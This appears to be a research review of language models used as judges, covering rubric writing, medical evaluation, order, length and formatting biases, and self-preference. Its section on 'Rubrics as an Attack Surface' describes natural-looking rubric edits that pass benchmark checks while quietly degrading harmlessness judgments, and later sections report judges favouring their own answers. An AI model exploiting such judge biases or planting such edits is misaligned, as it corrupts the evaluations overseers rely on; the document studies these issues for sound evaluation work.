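**Ratings or true/false.** Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight settings compared with true/false judgments. The small judge became more accurate with ratings in three of its four settings, but GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate in all four. Generators trained on ratings still did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Ratings also looked more stable when the judge repeated its work, partly because the measure counts a change from 7 to 8 as a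 tenth of a disagreement and a change from true to false as a whole one.

**Critique before or after the verdict.** Judges that gave the verdict first and the critique second produced the best generator in 12 of 16 comparisons and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings. Their critiques also supported their verdicts more often than those of critique-first judges did. The paper suggests that a weak judge that critiques first may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Verdict-first judges accepted more of the good answers, but also more of the bad ones.

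Judging the whole rubric in one call, rather than one criterion per call, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made the small judge more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less. Generators trained with batched verdicts did better than those trained with single-criterion verdicts in only six of 16 comparisons. However, batching is far cheaper because each answer takes only one call.

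A smaller check used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as both generator and judge. The results for ratings and verdict-first judging were similar to the earlier ones, with each ahead on three of four test sets. Batching was ahead on two and behind on two. The stronger judge was less sensitive to batching, so batching may do little harm with the frontier models of late 2026, but the paper didn't test them.

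### Why better judging did not always train better models

GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, yet they usually trained better generators. The training method, GRPO, helps explain this. It compares the eight answers to a question and pushes the generator towards those that scored above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the generator learns nothing from that question. In the paper's example, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. Ratings that put those six answers in roughly the right order can give the generator more to learn from than true-or-false verdicts, even if the individual numbers are a little off.

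Accuracy also counts mistakes that do no harm in training. If a judge wrongly passes all eight answers on one criterion, every score rises by the same amount, so the comparison between answers stays the same, as it does in best-of-N selection.

Ties can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the 1.7-billion-parameter generator's medical answers, leaving out the critique raised the tie rate from 35% to 69%, but the trained generator's HealthBench score was almost the same without critiques (0.262) as with them (0.261). Many of the other differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, ratings raised the smaller generator's HealthBench score from 0.158 to 0.164, while scores under true-or-false judging had a standard deviation of 0.014.

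The formats are therefore no more than sensible defaults for small judges. The results also provide little direct evidence about which format to use for picking the best of several answers, because the paper's selection tests all used a single score from 0 to 100.

### Physicians and a model on 823 encounters

All of this depends on having a good rubric already. Benchmarks come with rubrics, but someone has to write one for a new patient question, which takes a clinician about 18 minutes.

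That figure comes from Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. They studied Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product that turns recordings of medical visits into notes and chart entries. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 encounters, 736 real and 87 synthetic. Two clinicians worked independently on each encounter. Each first picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote criteria, typically five, all with positive weights.

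A rubric passed if it led the judge to prefer the same note as its author. The judge scored both notes three times, and the best note's lowest score had to be higher than the worst note's highest. Of the 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. So even a clinician who knows which note is better may struggle to write criteria that lead a judge to agree. In some cases the notes may have differed little, and one reviewer complained of having to draw distinctions that made no real difference.

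OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each encounter, from the same transcript and patient record but without having to pass this test. Shah and colleagues then took seven successive versions of Hyperscribe, generated ten notes per encounter with each, and checked whether different rubrics ranked the ten notes alike. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics rank 71% of pairs in the same order. The table gives the range of median values.

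| Rubrics compared | First four versions | Last three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| A clinician and o3 | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

On early versions of Hyperscribe, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other more than with o3's, but on later versions o3's caught up. By then Hyperscribe had improved, and the median score had risen from about 84% to 95%. With most notes close to full marks, there was less variation in scores for the rubrics to agree on, which would explain why agreement among the clinicians' rubrics fell. Shah and colleagues attribute the rise in o3's agreement partly to better model-written rubrics, but that is hard to reconcile with their method, since o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter. The notes must have changed in some way that suited its criteria.

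The cost difference is clearer. A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour, and o3's cost about two cents. But the task suited the model unusually well. The rubrics tested whether a note faithfully recorded a conversation, so o3 could work from the transcript, and the task didn't require knowledge of what treatment the patient should have had. The study also covers only one product and comes largely from the company that makes it.

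### RubricBench

Results are much worse on a harder test, *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair preferred by people. The questions cover chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, coding, and safety. The team looked for pairs that would mislead a judge, for example because the worse answer was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers.

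Each judge chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by people. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer that people preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
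| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Writing a rubric improved every judge's accuracy, mostly by a few points. Replacing that rubric with a human-written one added another 22 to 28 points. The gap was largest on safety questions, where most methods using model-written criteria got about 25% to 39% right and human-written criteria raised accuracy to around 90%.

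The models' rubrics were often long, but they missed many of the criteria in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating criteria, and the best recovered 54% of the human ones. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of those may have been reasonable, since the matching counts any criterion the annotators didn't write as an error.

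One question in the set asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a reply that makes up a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. A medical rubric could fail in the same way by rewarding correct arithmetic in a dose calculation for a child whose weight was not given.

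Using more computation to sample 32 rubrics instead of four didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini-3-Flash, by contrast, reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

These pairs are deliberately difficult, so the gap on everyday questions is probably smaller. But newer models don't seem to have closed it. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on the same benchmark with no rubric and 60.3% with one it wrote itself. A model-written rubric can also make accuracy much worse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites a result by Shen and colleagues in which simple generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%.

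The judges still made some errors with human rubrics. In some cases, the judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge counted how many of the other requirements each had met. Having a program calculate the final score would prevent the judge from overruling its own verdicts, but the program would still count points in much the same way unless the weights marked some criteria as essential.

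### Learning criteria from people's choices

A model can write better criteria if it has human judgements to learn from. *OpenRubrics* (2025) derives criteria by contrasting answers that people preferred with answers they rejected, and discards any criteria that don't reproduce the preference. Sun and colleagues built on this idea with about 36,600 preference pairs. Their system collects criteria that separate the better answer from the worse one, learns a weight for each, and then adds new criteria for the pairs it still gets wrong or nearly wrong. For a new question, it picks six criteria from the collection.

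With those six, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, against 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones. On safety, though, it scored only 83.8%, against 92.5% with the human rubrics. However, RubricBench took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the preferences of the same group of raters.

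In *From Cases to Criteria*, Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026) reuse old human rubrics instead. Their program groups criteria by what they require, so a rule about service charges in a restaurant rubric can help it write one about hotel fees. Accuracy on a held-out part of RubricBench rose from 47.1% to 53.3%, which closed 22% of the gap to human rubrics. Showing rubrics for similar questions to the model was less dependable, and in two of five settings it brought the result no closer to the human rubrics than working from the question alone did.

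### Looking up the medicine

None of these methods supplies medical facts. On HealthBench, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured some of the general intent of physicians' rubrics but missed the fine-grained clinical criteria. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* by having a model search for evidence before it writes a rubric.

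The system runs on Llama-3.3-70B. It turns the patient's question into three to five searches of trusted medical websites, combines the five best results into a summary and splits the summary into single facts. At the same time, it lists what the user seems to need and what information is missing. It then drafts a rubric, checks the draft against both lists, adds anything it left out and removes unsupported criteria.

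Chen and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 254 HealthBench conversations. They measured coverage, the share of the physicians' requirements that the generated rubric includes, and precision, the share of the generated requirements that the physicians' rubric supports.

| Source of the rubric | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 4.2 | 28.6 |
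| Llama-3.3-70B, one step | 6.3 | 30.4 |
| GPT-4o, one step | 40.8 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with retrieval and checking | 50.2 | 29.2 |

Retrieval may not explain all of the rise in coverage from 6.3% to 50.2%, because the full system also uses several steps instead of one. When Chen and colleagues removed the part that works out what the user needs, coverage fell by 14.6 points. Removing the part that splits the evidence into facts lowered it by only 0.4 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from analyzing the question more thoroughly. The full system still misses about half of what the physicians asked for.

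A second test measured whether the rubrics help a judge notice a single clinical error. GPT-4.1 altered a good reply in one respect, for instance by removing a warning or changing how urgently the patient should seek care. The judge gave the original the higher score in 18.5% of pairs with no rubric, 30.4% with GPT-4o's rubrics, and 38.2% with the retrieval-based ones. With the retrieval-based rubrics, the judge never scored the altered reply higher, but the remaining 61.8% of pairs were ties, which best-of-N selection would have to break by chance.

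Writing each rubric took six model calls and about 43 seconds. That is slow for a chat, though much faster than 18 minutes.

Coverage doesn't show whether two rubrics would choose the same answer. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing how their rubrics and physicians' rubrics ranked eight answers to each of 1,704 HealthBench questions. Their method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes any that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong model. The average rank correlation with the physicians' rubrics was 0.388, up from 0.339 before the additions and removals, and the highest of the six methods compared. Although the method used example answers by physicians, its rankings still often differed from those based on the physicians' criteria.

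### When the author shares the generator's blind spots

The patient with chest pain in the earlier example might mention that they took sildenafil (Viagra) last night and have a relative's nitroglycerin tablets in the house. Taking the two drugs together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If the generator lacks this information, some of its replies may suggest taking a tablet. If the same model then writes the rubric, the rubric will have no penalty for that advice and might even award points for it, since nitroglycerin is a common treatment for some kinds of chest pain. A judge could apply every criterion correctly and still choose the most dangerous reply.

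Sampling more rubrics from the same model may not help much. When Tkachenko and colleagues merged a model's five drafts, the average HealthBench rubric grew from 18 criteria to 90, but the correlation with physicians' rankings rose only from 0.339 to 0.367. A rubric from a different model might have different gaps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work that found generated rubrics to be consistent within one model but to vary considerably between models.

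In RubricBench, the same judges that wrote poor criteria did well when they received good ones, so they could often recognise requirements they had failed to think of. Better prompting or a search may fix these omissions, but a search is less likely to help when the model doesn't know that there is anything to look for. None of these studies measured how often a model's rubric leaves out the points that its own answers get wrong, which is what matters most when the same model writes both the rubric and the answers.

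Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which is practical for a benchmark but not for a live question. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues grouped physicians' HealthBench criteria by meaning and reduced them to 29 reusable ones, from which a model selects those that fit each new question. They report results comparable to human-written rubrics at much lower cost. This list works well for general faults, such as inventing a patient's test result, but it is too general to include a warning about combining sildenafil with nitroglycerin.

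## What sways a judge besides quality

Even with a good rubric, a judge can react to things unrelated to quality. Swapping two replies, reversing a list of possible scores or turning the same advice into bullet points sometimes makes the better reply lose. Unlike self-preference, these errors can affect any answer, whichever model wrote it.

### The order of two answers

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads one answer before the other. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that swapping the order could reverse the verdict. The usual check, called the swap test, is to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and see whether the same answer wins.

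Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested this on four small judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When they repeated 100 comparisons in the same order, no verdict changed. When they swapped the answers, 19 to 47 verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Across 534 pairs, the judges' first verdicts matched the reference label 60–69% of the time on pairs that didn't flip, but only 47–51% of the time on pairs that did, which is close to chance.

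Larger judges also change their verdicts when the two answers swap places. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself after a swap in 46.0% and 55.6% of pairs on two sets of long texts. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares replies containing advertising, eight judges had an average error of 31.4% on the swap test, and the best had 24.4%.

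The order of the answers can also determine whether a judge picks the wrong one. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) pairs correct mathematical proofs with faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 69.7% and 58.6%.

Some studies report a judge's overall lean towards one position instead of its flip rate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A small lean doesn't rule out a high flip rate, because a judge that flips half its verdicts has no lean if it favours the first position as often as the second.

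The lean also depends on the kind of text being judged. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest lean of 0.041 in that test. But when it compared news summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. GPT-5.4-mini's lean changed direction between two tests in Brocai and Becker (2026), *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Among the pairs where its verdict flipped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for school reading passages and 3% of the time for student essays. A correction tuned on one kind of text could therefore worsen the lean on another.

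### Close pairs and the swap test

Brocai and Becker argue that flips matter less than their number suggests, because most occur between texts of similar quality. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which text i beats text j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))),

where θ is a text's underlying strength. If the strengths are nearly equal, the probability is close to one half, so an inconsistent verdict is what the model predicts. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter.

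Errors on close pairs also tend to average out when a judge ranks many texts. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs, yet its ranking of 200 passages still correlated at 0.68 with teachers' rankings. Errors on widely separated pairs distort the ranking more because they tend to push a text's score in one direction.

This argument is less reassuring for best-of-N selection, which makes a single choice among similar candidates. A wrong choice between two nearly equal replies does little harm on average, but in medicine two replies can look nearly equal even though one contains a dangerous sentence.

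The swap test shows which verdicts are unstable, but not which answer is better. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) kept a verdict if it was the same in both orders and otherwise recorded a tie. On 400 ordinary comparisons, this raised agreement with people for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks attractive, agreement fell for all five, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Many of the new ties replaced correct verdicts.

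If a selection program must return an answer and picks at random whenever the two orders disagree, its accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the two orders, leaving aside pairs the judge calls a tie. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the proofs, that is about 77%, the same as one call in a random order. The second call helps only if the program acts on the disagreement, for example by asking a stronger judge or a clinician.

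Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second call by training a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would flip and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier ranked the first as riskier 62% to 85% of the time. A program could use these rankings to choose which pairs to check twice, but it would need access to the judge's internals.

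### The order of options and criteria

Direct scoring avoids the problem of comparing two answers, but the prompt may still list the scores to choose from. For a reply about chest pain, 1 might mean "misses the emergency" and 5 "clearly tells the user to call an ambulance". Listing the scores from 5 to 1 instead shouldn't change the result.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score's position in the rubric affects how often a model judge chooses it. Their method, balanced permutation, has the judge rate each answer with ten versions of a five-point list. Five versions rotate the order 1–2–3–4–5 and five rotate the reverse order, so each score appears exactly twice in each position. A judge that responded only to the score descriptions would choose each position about 20% of the time. On the two datasets with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B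 chose the last position 29% and 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 26% and 28% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference.

Yes-or-no criteria may also be subject to position bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma-3-27B's bias was 0.17 with two options, 0.07 with three, 0.11 with five and 0.22 with nine.

The order of the criteria matters as well when the judge scores several in one call. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 on a five-point scale. (The errors from putting a whole rubric into one call are a related problem.)

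These effects can change which candidate wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidates per prompt, once with a single fixed list and once with scores averaged over the ten balanced lists. This supposedly cosmetic choice changed the top candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. The new winner wasn't necessarily better, and some changes probably happened because averaging broke ties between whole-number scores.

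The remedy takes fairly little work. Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones, and three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement for judges that benefited.

### Length and formatting

A longer answer may be better because it includes a warning that the shorter one omits. To separate length from content, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. A second set paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, with headings, bold text and bullet points, and the correct verdict for every pair in both sets was a tie.

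The table gives the share of verdicts favoring the longer or formatted version minus the share favoring the other. Zero means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted version.

| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

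The effect of length differed between judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. Formatting had a large effect on every judge except GPT-4o. It might make answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four model judges with the strongest preference for it chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

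Norman and colleagues found almost no length effect. Across their 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Those judges included Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test. However, Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, while Soumik tried to remove the differences in quality. A judge may favour length mainly when the answers are similar in quality. If so, the effect would matter more among similar candidates from one generator than on a typical benchmark.

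A program can remove the formatting from every candidate before the judge sees it. Asking the judge to reason step by step also helped partly, cutting the markdown preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Differences in length are harder to remove without removing content.

### Strict and generous judges

Judges also differ in how lenient they are. In *UXBench* (2026), judges from the Gemini family often rated more than 90% of a model's answers "Good", while GPT-5.2 gave most models outside its own family much lower scores. Family preference may explain part of that gap, but judges can differ in leniency without it.

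A judge that is equally lenient toward every candidate still picks the right one in best-of-N selection, but it can let a bad answer past a pass mark. Suppose a clinic's system sends a reply only if it scores at least 70 and otherwise refers the question to a nurse. Three candidates deserve 40, 55 and 62, so the nurse should get the question. A judge that is 15 points too lenient scores them 55, 70 and 77. The ranking is still correct, but the system now sends the third reply instead of referring the question. Leniency can also change the winner if different judges score different candidates, because a more lenient judge may score a weaker reply.

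Correlation can't reveal a constant error, since adding 15 points to every score leaves it unchanged. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, therefore measured agreement as well, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. They describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with human scores is an excellent 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 real judges they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and only 27 also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

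### When the same call gives a different verdict

A judge may give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero, the setting that should make its verdicts repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs through Google's cloud platform. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts on a comparison ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects small rounding differences that arise when servers process many requests together, but did not test for the cause.

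The variation was concentrated in a minority of cases. In one benchmark, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of all comparisons, but on about 40% of those where its verdict ever changed. A 40% disagreement rate corresponds to a split between 8–2 and 7–3 over ten runs. Dividing 4.9% by 40% gives the share of comparisons where the verdict ever changed, roughly one in eight.

Direct scores also varied. Ayyagari had the judges score each answer separately from 1 to 10 and checked which of two models scored higher on each question. Between runs, that result changed in 5.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 12% to 15% for two versions of Claude Sonnet, counting changes to or from a tie. These errors largely averaged out in Gemini's overall ranking of ten models. The same models made the top three and top five in every run.

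### Repeating the wrong verdict

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, compared repeatability with correctness in a medical task. Four models used a six-part rubric to score 122 patient summaries written by medical students. Each model scored every summary five times at temperature zero. Two experts had already agreed on reference scores. The table shows the results for prompts without scored examples. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two ratings, measures how well the five runs agreed.

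| Judge | Agreement between runs (Fleiss' kappa) | Exact match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 59% |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same scores every time, but only 59% of them matched the experts' scores. Mistral Large's scores varied much more between runs but matched the experts' much more often. Adding three scored examples with explanations and an instruction to reason step by step raised the match rate to 71% for Claude and 77% for Mistral Large.

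Norman and colleagues found the same mismatch in pairwise comparison. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, but they also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability.

Averaging repeated calls therefore solves only part of the problem. Write the score from call r as

S_r = Q + b + e_r,

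where Q is the answer's true quality, b is an error that recurs in every call and e_r is a chance error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the chance errors are independent, averaging R calls gives Q + b plus a chance error with standard deviation σ/√R. More calls shrink the chance error towards zero, but b stays the same.

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls can make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose one reply deserves 80 and another deserves 75, but the judge always gives the second 8 extra points for its bullet points. If each score also has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, the better reply wins 36% of the time when the judge scores each reply once. It wins only 14% of the time when the program averages nine calls per reply, because averaging reduces the random error that sometimes outweighed the bias.

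The program can reduce a systematic error only by varying whatever causes it. Xu and colleagues compared ten calls that listed the possible scores in one fixed order with ten calls that listed them in different orders. Scores from the varied calls correlated detectably better with human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons and detectably worse in none. Reordering won't help, though, if the judge lacks the information that two drugs interact.

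### Small edits to the rubric

Developers often revise a rubric and then check that the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes how this check can fail, through what it calls rubric-induced preference drift. After an edit, the judge agrees with the benchmark labels as well as before, but its accuracy falls by up to 27.9% on another kind of question, the target domain. The new errors also tend in the same direction.

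For example, a developer might add "avoids unnecessary warnings" to a general rubric. The judge might still choose the same answers to everyday questions but, on questions about chest pain, start to favour replies that leave out the warning signs of a heart attack. This bias would not cancel out as leniency does, because it raises some candidates' scores relative to others.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, report falls of up to 27.9% in judgements of harmlessness and 9.5% in judgements of helpfulness. They searched for edits that would have this effect, so the figures don't show how often ordinary revisions cause it. But the edits looked natural and passed the benchmark check, so agreement on general questions is weak evidence that a rubric will work on medical ones. Developers need to test a rubric on the kind of question they plan to use it for.

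### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A judge's verdict should depend on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how well they could predict verdicts without seeing the answer. They had a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, mark answers from four models against HealthBench criteria, then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the criterion alone.

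The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88. Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on "met" verdicts and its accuracy on "not met" verdicts, so always guessing the more common verdict would score 0.50. The wording of a criterion therefore helps predict the verdict.

That doesn't mean the judge ignored the replies, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most replies will meet "Is written in clear language", and few will meet a criterion that requires a particular drug at a particular dose. Someone who knew only the criteria could therefore predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association and don't claim to have shown a cause.

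They ran two further, more direct tests of the judge. In the first, another model wrote a pair of replies, one meant to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. They were the same in 44.4% and differed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Some replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check, but this is a poor result for a judge.

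The second test kept the reply and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another. This result is harder to interpret, because a reply can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a reply that never mentions doubling the dose of warfarin fails both "Recommends a double dose" and "Advises against a double dose". In most of the cases, the judge returned "not met" both times.

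Like leniency, a tendency to mark the same criterion as met for every reply wouldn't change which one wins. The first of these further tests is more worrying, because selection depends on the judge's ability to detect when one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't. That test used only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, and stronger judges may do much better.

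## Measuring whether a judge favours its own answers

The simplest measure of self-preference is the average score a judge gives its own answers minus the average it gives other models' answers. A positive difference may mean that the judge is biased or that it writes better answers, and this measure can't separate the two.

Suppose physicians have worked out what every answer deserves on a 100-point scale. The table uses invented numbers for four judges.

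| Judge | Own answers: deserved | Own answers: given | Others' answers: deserved | Others' answers: given | Simple gap | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 | +10 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | +10 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 | +5 | −5 |

Judge A looks biased but scores every answer correctly. Judge B looks fair, although it adds ten points to its own weak answers. Judge C adds ten points to everything, which is leniency. Judge D gives itself the higher score and is still too hard on itself. The last column comes from

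self-preference = (own given − own deserved) − (others given − others deserved).

Nobody knows the deserved scores, so researchers have to estimate them or use methods that don't require them. Each method can fail in a different way.

### Correcting with reference scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated self-preference with a regression. Slightly simplified, it is

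judge's score = α_j + β_j · R + γ_j · own + λ · family + error.

R is the reference score for the answer, α_j is judge j's general leniency, and β_j measures how closely the judge's scores follow the reference. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the bonus judge j gives its own answers at equal quality. λ is the same kind of bonus for answers from related models, which keeps family preference separate from self-preference. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two answers both have a reference score of 0.5, the judge gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

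Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on six aspects, including helpfulness and correctness, and their average rating served as the reference. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. The favouritism added only around 0.02 to a score, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of that size can decide which of two good models ranks higher.

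The regression assumes that annotators and judges have the same preferences, apart from the judges' self-preference. If a judge favours long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the regression can count its preference for length as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues corrected for length, and their estimates hardly changed.

Noisy reference scores can also make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a judge tracks true quality perfectly, its own answers are 10 points better than the rest, and half the variation in the annotators' ratings is noise. The noise halves the estimate of β, so the regression attributes only 5 of the 10 points to quality and the other 5 to self-preference. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. The results were similar when scores from an unrelated family of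 judges were the reference, so noise in these annotators' ratings probably isn't the whole explanation.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used pairwise comparisons instead. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that a "gold" panel of three other models awards to it. In symbols,

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

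Here δ is how much better the judge's answer is than its opponent's, b is the judge's bias towards itself, and E is the average over questions.

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B and gave itself 52.3% of the wins. The panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score, the difference between the two figures, was −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would suggest that Qwen slightly favoured its own answers, because Llama gave Qwen 50.0% on the same pairs.

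The panel is itself made of models, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on 100 pairs. The two sets of judgments still gave the stronger model similar overall win rates, at 66% and 63%. A DBG score of two or three points is therefore hard to interpret.

The formula causes two other problems. First, the same bias produces different DBG scores against different opponents. With b = 0.5, a judge gains 12 points when the two answers are equally good (δ = 0) but less than 2 when its own is far better (δ = 3), because it would have won nearly every comparison without the bias. Second, the score can be high without any self-preference. A judge that tossed a coin would award itself half the wins, so if it deserved only a tenth of them, its DBG score would be +40.

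This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that larger models are less biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. The smallest model may have strongly favoured its own answers, or it may just have been guessing.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by comparing only answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Self-preference is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus the baseline rate at which it picks a designated answer in both orders when two other models wrote the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did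 so in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero.

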